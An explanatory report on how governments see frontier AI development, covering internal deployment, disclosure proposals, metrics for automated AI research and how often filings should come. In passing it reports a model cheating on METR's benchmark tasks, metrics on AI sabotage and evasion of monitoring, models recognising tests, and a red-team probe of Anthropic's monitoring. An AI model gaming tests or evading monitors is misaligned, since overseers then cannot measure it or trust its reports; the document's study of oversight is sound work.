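# How Decision Makers See Frontier AI Development: Monitoring, Forecasting and Oversight

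## What governments can and cannot see of frontier AI

Governments mostly learn about frontier AI models late, and mostly from the companies that built them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A developer is a company or other body, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains these models. A decision maker is a person or body with the power to act on AI development, such as a minister, a legislature, a regulator or a company's own board. Visibility is the extent to which a decision maker can get timely, reliable information about what developers are building, using and planning. The information gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its systems and what a decision maker knows about them.

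Monitoring, forecasting and oversight are all meant to narrow that gap. Monitoring repeatedly collects evidence about what is happening now. Forecasting estimates what will happen next, when, and how likely it is. Oversight examines a developer's conduct and checks whether its claims are true, with some power to demand answers or correction.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 shows how monitoring, forecasting and oversight differ. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, staff began using an early version on 24 February. The card was published on 7 April. With good monitoring, a minister would have known in March that Anthropic had a model well ahead of anything it sold. Forecasters would have estimated how likely a rival was to match it by a given date. Overseers would have checked whether the 24-hour safety review that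 Anthropic says it ran before wide internal use happened as described. The three jobs also depend on one another. Forecasters need to know about the latest models to make good forecasts, and monitoring based only on company announcements is unreliable unless someone can check them.

### Why the gap exists

Developers train models on computers that they own or rent, and outsiders rarely have much information about a model until its release. After a public launch, users report on the model, researchers analyse it, journalists cover it and competitors scrutinise it. None of this happens while a model stays in internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They conclude that regulators cannot reliably work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what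 those systems can do or how companies use them. Regulators can see more in some other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before testing starts.

Trade secrets account for much of the rest of what governments cannot see. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, describes what staff at AI companies know that a well-connected outsider does not. Most of it is commercially valuable or otherwise sensitive, and Buck and Anders think the most important part concerns how companies train models to behave safely. As an older example, they say people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which relate a model's best size to the amount of training data,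 before DeepMind published them. Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive, so even a willing informant will often have only part of the information.

Commercial incentives can also favour keeping the best models for internal use. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a company selling a model good at AI research gives its competitors the means to catch up, and the temptation to hold such a model back grows as the model improves. Company leaders may also have political motives for secrecy. Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) suggests they may fear a public backlash, or fear that the government will shut them down. It compares them to the managers of the Manhattan Project,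 who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money. These motives are predictions, and nobody has documented them in an AI company. Competition also encourages release, since a developer with close rivals loses customers by waiting.

A shortage of experts in government further limits what officials can understand about frontier AI. A safety argument hundreds of pages long is of little use to an office where nobody can find its weak step. In a scenario about a future project, Kokotajlo expects secrecy to make this worse, because a president who cannot judge a company's safety argument would hesitate to consult outside experts who might leak. Companies also lack some expertise that governments have. AI Frontiers points out that no private company knows as much as the government about defending against foreign intelligence services.

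Regulators also face a legal obstacle. A regulator normally establishes that a case falls under its authority before demanding documents. Kwon and Casper observe that, for an internal model, the regulator cannot yet demand the facts that would establish its authority, namely how much computing power went into training and what the model can do. Recent reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union only partly solve this problem.

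### Five kinds of hidden fact

A developer can keep five kinds of information to itself: whether a model exists, what it can do, how the company uses it, how the company safeguards it, and what the company plans next.

Governments need to know that a model exists before they can ask anything else about it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, later reviewed part of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that neither the report nor the review applies to Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic staff had begun using, also in February. Anyone who relied on the report in March therefore had a careful analysis that did not cover the company's most capable model.

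A government can know that a model exists without knowing what it can do. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the public learned this from Anthropic. Sometimes the developer does not know either. Buck and Anders recall that the reception of ChatGPT surprised the people who had worked on it. Internal models can also change after they are assessed. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day through February, adding new tools and training it further on the company's own code. By March the assessment may describe a system that no longer exists, although no single change looked large enough to report.

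AI companies' internal use of their models is harder to see than the models' capabilities, because it leaves outsiders no product to examine. On a company's own network, a model may read private code, start training runs or direct other models, which a customer's chatbot cannot do there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. Outsiders know this figure because Amodei chose to mention it, and it is a poor substitute for proper measures of how far AI has automated AI research.

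Safeguards on internal models are often weaker than those on the public versions. Companies commonly give researchers "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with any request, because refusals interfere with the work. Safeguard failures can also remain unknown outside the company. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-running model after monitoring found behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. The public learned of the failure, the pause and the restored access from the company.

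Outsiders have the least evidence of a developer's plans. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. An outsider could hardly have detected that decision, because there was no training run to observe.

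These examples are a biased sample because they include only what became public. Nearly all of them became public because a developer decided to publish, and a developer can publish with its reputation or customers in mind. Employees are the main other source. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report about models that the two companies had not released, drew on more than two dozen sources. Such leaks can help a government decide where to look, but ministers cannot count on receiving them or easily check them.

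### The olympiad model of 2025

In July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI arranged the marking itself. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the scores, according to Wei's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Wei added that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched a few weeks later, was a different model.

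The best public model was therefore some way behind OpenAI's best model. Gizmodo reported that none of the public models researchers tried on the same problems scored above 13 points, while a bronze medal required 19. The research group Epoch AI was less impressed by the gap. It thought the public models had done decently, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solving one problem outright when allowed its best of four attempts. Months earlier, it had argued that existing models already had much of what they needed to solve such problems. Someone who followed the public models closely could probably have foreseen much of the result. That is encouraging for forecasters, though predicting that some company will soon have an ability is weaker knowledge than learning that a particular company has it.

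This case is also mild, because OpenAI wanted people to know about the model. The announcement revealed the first kind of hidden fact and part of the second. Nobody could infer from an olympiad score how good the model was at breaking into computers, what OpenAI's staff were using it for, or what restrictions it ran under. Outsiders could not test it either. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model* later reported that the company was still preparing a version for release.

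By the next olympiad, the ability had become cheap. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test in which Cline, a coding-tool company, gave the 2026 problems to several models and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, scored 30 points against a gold cutoff of 29. The comparison is rough because the problems differ from year to year, but within about a year the ability went from one company's private experiment to something almost anybody could run. That is harmless in mathematics, but with an ability like the one Mythos Preview showed in finding software flaws, a government would want to prepare defences before the ability spread. It can do so only if it knows that a company already has the ability.

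### How long the lag lasts

Estimates of how long a capability exists before the public learns of it are partly guesses, and they measure different intervals. In April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that the gap between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement was typically three to nine months. In 2026, Buck and Anders guessed that a crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months into the future to be as useful as a job inside a frontier company.

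| Case or estimate | What the clock measures | Length | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of the main training phase to release in 2023 | About 7 months | Past case, from Buck and Anders |
| OpenAI's o1 | First known existence, November 2023, to release in September 2024 | 10 months | Past case, from Buck and Anders |
| Typical frontier capability | First existence to public announcement | 3–9 months | Guess by Kokotajlo, 2025 |
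| Inside knowledge at one company | Value to a well-connected outside researcher | 2.5 months | Guess by Buck and Anders, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use to publication of the system card | 42 days | Dates from Anthropic, 2026 |

The 2.5-month figure is probably too low for most governments, because Buck regularly talks to staff at AI companies and hears gossip that a minister's office usually does not. The figure also measures how useful private knowledge is for safety work, not how long any one fact takes to reach outsiders.

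Buck and Anders think that competition had shortened the lag by 2026, and the 42 days for Mythos Preview fit that view. But that figure covers only the time until Anthropic described the model. Anthropic decided against general release and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, so most outsiders could read about the model but not try it. Later in 2026, release looked even less automatic. In June, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, and by November Mills's sources were describing models that staff feared were too unsafe to release at all. The public may be hearing about models sooner while outsiders wait longer to test them, but there are too few cases to be sure.

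Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capability index. Epoch AI can measure this lag because both kinds of model are available for scoring. Nobody outside a company can measure how far its released models trail its internal ones, because only the company can score the internal ones.

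The significance of a lag in months also depends on the pace of progress. AI Frontiers cited METR's finding, as of August 2025, that the length of software task a model can complete about half the time was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, a model that is *t* months ahead handles tasks 2^(*t*/7) times as long, which is 1.3 times as long for a lag of 2.5 months and 2.4 times for nine months. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the same lags would correspond to tasks 1.6 and 5.9 times as long. The capability gap can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Buck and Anders expect a worse outcome, in which a company whose AI speeds up its own research pulls ahead and feels less pressure to release anything.

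Amodei has suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes also requiring that the model be in public use for at least 90 days of that period. This would let outsiders see each model before it helped build the next. The requirement would be hard to apply to models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because wide access looked dangerous.

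### Strict rules, few rules

People who want strict rules need early warning of AI developments. If a company's duties begin only when it releases a model, they don't cover the months of internal use before release. During those months, the model may already be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, according to Acharya and Delaney in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. Rules also take time to draft. Buck and Anders worry that if progress is very fast, the public could have its say only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

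People who want few rules need grounds for not acting. Anthropic judged in the Mythos Preview card that catastrophic risks remained low, but it was less confident than for any earlier model in its conclusion about whether AI was sharply accelerating its own development. A minister who wants to leave the industry alone can cite this judgement, but opponents will point out that it comes from a company that new rules would restrict. The same finding from a body with no stake in it would be much stronger evidence.

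AI Frontiers gives supporters of light regulation another reason to care about what governments can see. It argues that public fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 produced rules so strict that construction of new US nuclear plants stalled until 2013, and that an AI disaster could do the same to AI. The parallel is loose, since high costs also held back nuclear building. The resulting proposal is stronger. It calls for minimal oversight of basic models and heavier duties as models approach human level at sensitive tasks. A government can run such a scheme only if it knows which models belong in each group. Otherwise it has to burden everybody or nobody, so light, targeted regulation may need more visibility than rules that treat all models alike.

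The main objection to giving governments more visibility is that secrets leak. AI Frontiers regards internal models as prime targets for foreign theft and wants any new transparency measures to protect them. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner but thinks people exaggerate the harm, because China's government will probably find out anyway. He says Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The risk depends largely on what a company hands over. A thief can run stolen weights, but a rival gains little from reading a safety argument or test scores. Training methods are riskier to share than those documents because a competitor could start using a good one at once.

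## Deciding what information is needed, and how fresh it must be

Anything a company hands over can leak, and someone has to collect, protect and read it, so a government needs a way to decide what to ask for. It can start with a decision it may have to make, then identify the facts that would change that decision. For each fact, officials choose an indicator (a measurable sign picked in advance) and name the office that should receive it. They can leave out questions whose answers could not change what anyone does.

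### From a decision back to an indicator

Delaying a model's release, paying for defences and opening talks with another state call for quite different information.

| Decision | Fact that would change it | Indicator | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | The model would help attackers far more than public models do | Its lead over the best public model on cyber and biological tests; share of attempts to get round its safeguards that succeed | The government's testing body, which advises the minister |
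| Fund defences | A dangerous ability will soon be cheap and widespread | Date when the first developer has it; usual lag before downloadable models match it | Cybersecurity or health agency, and the finance ministry |
| Open talks with another state | AI is speeding up AI research, and the other state's developers are close behind | Rate of improvement at each leading developer; lag between the two countries' best models | Head of government, foreign ministry and intelligence services |

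Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. An official deciding whether to allow its release would need detailed test results, but a cybersecurity agency could start preparing as soon as it knew the model existed, because similar abilities would spread. On Epoch AI's index, downloadable models have trailed the best released ones by about four months in 2026. If that lag holds here, learning of the model when internal use began, six weeks before the announcement, would have given the agency about a third more time to prepare.

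Rough arithmetic can show whether a fact is worth asking for. Suppose that repairing vulnerable hospital software costs $50 million and would prevent $400 million of damage if a model able to exploit it spread within a year. The repairs are worth their cost if the chance of such a model spreading is above 50/400, or 12.5%. Officials put the chance at 10%, so they would not pay. Now suppose a report on one company's internal models would either raise their estimate to 40% or lower it to 5%. For the two estimates to average 10%, the chance of the higher one must be one in seven. If the estimate rises to 40%, the government pays for the repairs and gains 0.4 × 400 − 50 = $110 million on average. A one-in-seven chance of that gain makes the report worth about $16 million. A report that could only move the estimate to 12% or 8% is worth nothing for this decision, because the government would refuse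 to pay either way.

Talks with another state depend on facts that change more slowly. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. A president weighing that request would want to know whether AI research is accelerating, how close foreign developers are, and whether each side could check that the other was keeping an agreement. These facts seldom change in a week, and a false claim about any of them could wreck the talks, so accuracy matters more than speed.

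### Categories of information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of what developers could report, in three categories. The first, development and deployment, covers technical details of the most advanced systems, current and upcoming training runs, and a company's current and expected uses for its models. The second, risks and harms, covers safety assessments, evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or weapons development, and incidents, including near misses. The third, mitigations, covers the methods a company uses to make models behave as intended, its safeguards against misuse, and its security and internal review, including occasions when these failed.

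Under their scheme, only governments would receive the development information, which is commercially sensitive. Information on risks and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but developers would have to contribute information to receive it. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to be able to protect secrets, understand the information, and act on it impartially. They suggest that specialist agencies may be the right recipients for cyber and biological findings.

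The categories overlap. A new method for controlling a model's behaviour, for example, is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage, and Kolt and colleagues give no precise rule for classifying it. A company could exploit this by labelling anything it wanted to keep from rivals as development.

IFP's report of August 2026 concentrates on the automation of AI research. It names five categories that would help policymakers and the public:

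- general AI capabilities and the science of AI, such as how extra computing power translates into ability;
- capabilities that matter for AI research, from writing code and designing chips to choosing experiments and managing a team;
- each company's own automation, including the tasks it gives to AI, how often people review the work, how it divides its computing power, and how far its internal models exceed its public ones;
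- risk management practices and incidents;
- model behaviour specifications, the documents that set out the values and rules a company trains its models to follow.

Kolt and colleagues' categories would give a government a good description of a model and its dangers. IFP adds information about how the company develops its next model, such as how much of its progress comes from more computing power, better algorithms or better data. This helps a government predict the pace of future progress. Progress that depends on buying more chips slows when money or chips run short, while algorithms written by AI might lead to more capable AI that writes still better algorithms.

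IFP also prefers disclosure to the public, with some especially sensitive facts going only to the US government. It argues that frontier companies in the US and China already understand most of the general science, so publication would barely change who is ahead. This is plausible for broad scaling laws but less convincing for how one company divides its computing power, which rivals could use to infer its strategy. In that case, IFP relies on the argument that the public interest outweighs the commercial harm. It recommends a legal duty to disclose information about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and behaviour specifications, but not capabilities or research automation. The most useful additions to the 2024 list would therefore depend on companies volunteering them.

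### Questions about models in internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) turns such categories into questions that a company could answer. The proposal covers any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train other models. Kwon and Casper's definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. The wider definition seems better for this purpose, since a model that customers can use may do just as much damage if it tampers with its successor's training.

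| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal computing work that goes to internal models; areas where they are well ahead of public models |
| Usage | Tasks; whether models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how |
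| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts by staff to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; rules for employees; behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices |

Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think offer large benefits and place little burden on companies: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training pipeline human experts review. This is a reasonable place to begin, but the burden is low partly because the list leaves out revealing items. A minister who received only this information would not learn how long models work unsupervised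 or what share of computing power they use.

One proposal is for a new report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. One possible trigger is a change that invalidates the company's last safety case, its written argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) likewise recommends a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Both triggers depend on the company's judgement of which changes are large enough to report, and a company that makes frequent changes may rush its reports. A fixed deadline helps with the first problem, because a report is due even if the company decides that nothing significant has changed.

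The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive detail. There is some evidence that safeguards improve when outsiders can examine them. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. They also see a danger in publishing figures on computing power, because a company that saw a rival shift resources towards internal research might speed up its own.

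### Measuring the automation of AI research

Even a full description of a company's internal models may not show how much they speed up its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this speed-up and its consequences. The table includes only some of the weaknesses the paper lists.

| Metric | What to measure | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
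| AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as reproducing papers or choosing ideas | Real research is messier |
| Trials with people | Performance of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Costly, and depends on the people's skill |
| Tests of oversight | Share of deliberate sabotage that monitoring catches | Gives no evidence on whether AI would try it unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Models may recognise a test |
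| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Causes are hard to separate |
| Staff surveys | Speed-ups that researchers report | People misjudge their own gains |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Subjective and commercially sensitive |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, directing AI and reviewing its work | Hours are a poor guide to output |
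| Reviews of past work | Share of AI-made work with defects, by level of human review | Some defects stay hidden |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research | AI may evade detection |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring changes for many reasons |
| Use of computing power | Split between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Companies use different categories |
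| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Also rises with chip prices |
| AI permissions | Actions AI may take, and the approval each requires | Practice can differ from policy |

Several of these metrics are relevant to what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, which is the oversight the research process needs minus the oversight it gets. By oversight they mean understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code. They distinguish this gap from oversight capacity, the staff, skill and tools available, because a company with plenty of capacity may still skip checks to save time.

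Suppose a company's AI makes 1,000 code changes a week, of which 600 deserve careful review and 400 get it, leaving a gap of 200. A year later the AI makes 2,000 changes a week, 1,200 deserve review, and better tools let staff review 700. The company can truthfully announce that it reviews 75% more code, but the gap has grown to 500. Automation can also narrow the gap, since AI can free people to review, keeps detailed logs of its own work and may come to make fewer mistakes than people do. In practice, the number of changes that deserve review is hard to determine, because people disagree about how much checking is enough. Chan and colleagues look for changes in the level of oversight needed rather than setting an absolute level. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the need for oversight has probably risen.

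Many of the metrics also lag behind events, and a small rise in the share of work that AI automates can greatly speed up a project. A government tracking that share could therefore mistake a large change for a small one. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace. The project takes a tenth of the time. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the automated share rises by only five points, to 95%, but the project takes half as long as it did at 90%.

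Some measurements already exist. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. This method gives stronger evidence than a survey, but the pilot covered only one well-defined task.

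Chan and colleagues propose that companies collect most of the data and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps of industry totals. Reporting would start with high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing power and capital share.

### Freshness, detail, reliability and comparability

For each indicator, officials should specify how fresh, detailed, reliable and comparable the information has to be, because the indicator's name doesn't make this clear. "Share of changes reviewed by a human" could be last year's figure for a whole company or yesterday's for one project, and the reviewer may have spent an hour or ten seconds on each change.

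Freshness is the maximum age a fact may have when the decision maker uses it. That age is longer than the interval between reports because testing, writing and reading all take time.

The level of detail depends on the smallest unit the company reports on. A company might review 95% of all its code changes but only half of the changes to the pipeline that trains its next model, and an overall average would hide this. Finer detail also reveals more to a thief or a rival, so officials should ask for no more than the decision needs. An agency deciding whether to start patching software, for example, may need only a yes-or-no answer.

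Reliability depends on the likely error and on who has checked the figure. An outsider could check a claimed review rate by sampling the company's logs. If the true rate is 80%, a random sample of 100 changes will usually come within 8 points of it, and a sample of 400 within 4. Capability measurements are often much rougher. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model can complete about half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated this at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a plausible range from 170 to 729. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks and testing software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times behind these figures. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one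 plausible kind of error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A government can therefore rely on the trend when it considers talks, but should be wary of delaying a release because of one model's estimated horizon.

Comparability means that two developers' figures measure the same thing. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated their average productivity gain from Mythos Preview at four times. METR's pilot found 1.8 times, which was one model's advantage over another on a single task. In November 2026 METR also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which measured the pace at which the company's benchmark scores rise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the assessment's main measurement as 1.9 times. These are three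 different measures, though a headline could report any of them as "AI makes research faster". The 1.9 figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

### How much changes between filings

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Officials who receive a company's reports once a quarter can therefore be about 3.5 points behind, which is almost exactly the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released the following March.

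Task length grows exponentially. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by about 35% in three months (2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35). Seven months is METR's rounded figure for the years since 2019, and growth has been faster lately. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later that year, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave it as four months, close to the 131-day estimate. The table below repeats the calculation for a 91-day quarter, and then for a case where the company takes 30 days to prepare its filing and officials take another 30 to act on it.

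| Assumed pace | Change after 91 days | Change after 151 days |
|---|---|---|
| Index rises 14 points a year | 3.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Task length doubles every 196 days | 38% longer | 71% longer |
| Task length doubles every 131 days | 62% longer | 2.2 times as long |
| Task length doubles every 89 days | 2.0 times as long | 3.2 times as long |

The 131-day row is probably the best guide, since the 89-day estimate rests on a shorter run of data. METR's uncertainty range for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, which implies quarterly growth of between 48% and 80%. Even the low end is well above the 35% that the older figure implies.

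Officials can also calculate how old a figure can be before it is no longer usable. If they can accept growth of a fraction *g* since the measurement, the maximum age is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1 + *g*). For growth of 25% and a doubling time of 131 days, that is 42 days. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, which leaves about a month for everything else.

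Actual progress comes in jumps. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by six points between September and December 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and then o1, but did not move in the twelve weeks after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Epoch AI's trend line gave 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November 2026, with a 90% range from 164 to 174, so extending the line is a poor substitute for a new measurement. Very frequent filings would also be of limited use, because Epoch AI's uncertainty about a leading model's score is often around three points either way, and a monthly rise of 1.2 points would be hard to tell from noise.

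Fixed filing dates are a poor way to learn that a new model exists. Suppose that companies file every 91 days, and that a model's internal use begins at a random point in the cycle and stays unannounced for 42 days, as with Mythos Preview. The chance that a filing date falls within those 42 days is 42/91, or 46%, so the public announcement would come first more often than not. It would make more sense to require notice within days of a new model's first internal use and after any serious incident, with test scores following when they are ready. Companies can report figures on computing power and staff quarterly, and rules on staff access need an update only when they change.

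### When companies are judged by the number

A measure can stop being informative once a company's reputation, sales or legal duties depend on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a company makes 100 changes to its training pipeline, experts review 60 of them, and a regulator then requires experts to review 90%. The company could split the 60 reviewed changes into 360 small ones. Experts would then review 360 out of 400 changes, which is 90%, but the same 40 changes would still go unreviewed.

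Incident counts can make a company with good detection look worse, because a company that looks harder for sabotage by its models finds more of it. If regulators punish high counts, they reward poor detection. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies might understate how much research they have automated to avoid government intervention.

When a result is close to a threshold, a company's preference for one side can affect how it describes the result. Anthropic's safety policy, as Chan and colleagues quote it, set a threshold at compressing two years of earlier AI progress into one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said AI had markedly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A fuller version, which METR read in private, put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do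 exceed this factor". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording matched the central estimate but gave readers little indication of how close it was to two. METR's own later measurement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so nobody could say with confidence whether the company had reached two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

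AI models can also exploit a test without anyone at the company intending it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

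Even honest high scores can also give a poor picture of useful work. Developers can most easily train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and those tasks also make convenient benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update included tasks requiring more judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

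Officials can make indicators harder to game by pairing them. If the share of code that is reviewed rises to 90% but the number of defects found later does not fall, reviewers are probably skimming. Incident counts are easier to interpret alongside the share of planted sabotage attempts that a company's monitors catch. A company that reports 10 incidents and catches 30% of planted attempts may have had about 33 real ones, while a company that reports 19 and catches 95% may have had 20. These estimates assume that real sabotage is as easy to catch as planted sabotage, which is doubtful, but they are still better than ranking companies by raw counts. Figures that the company did not compile also help. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders begin with headcount and computing power, which they can partly estimate from public sources.

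## Monitoring from public evidence and intelligence

Governments can learn a good deal about frontier AI without a developer's help. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments hire staff and build tools to do this. Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that officials relied too much on ad hoc meetings of experts and that AI progress kept catching them off guard.

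### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI systems already in use and to track research for signs of what was coming. One model for the testing was Gender Shades, a 2018 academic audit that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such testing to be continuous because companies keep updating their products.

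To track research, governments would count papers in each field, follow scores on standard benchmarks, estimate the computing power behind published results, and work out who controlled the chips, data and skilled people. A government that noticed a burst of papers on automated hacking, for example, could spend more on cyberdefence. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to examine mostly what an ordinary customer could buy, rather than seek privileged access to company secrets. Some security work would still need classified data or confidential information from companies.

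Much of this monitoring now exists, though often outside government. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work. Nonprofits and universities do much of the rest. Epoch AI, for example, tracks capabilities and computing power. Whittlestone and Clark had feared that if governments did not act, companies would fund monitoring that suited their commercial interests. Monitoring by nonprofits is better than that, but governments cannot direct what organizations like Epoch AI measure.

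The government testers also have more access than was proposed in 2021. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI compared a Chinese model with closed American models that had their safeguards switched off, a test that ordinary customers could not have arranged.

### Tests of released models

Anyone can buy access to a closed model, or download an open-weight one and run it on private machines. UK AISI published its first public overview of its own testing in December 2025. The overview covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). By then the institute had tested more than 30 models but had shared the results mostly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

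Such findings go out of date quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

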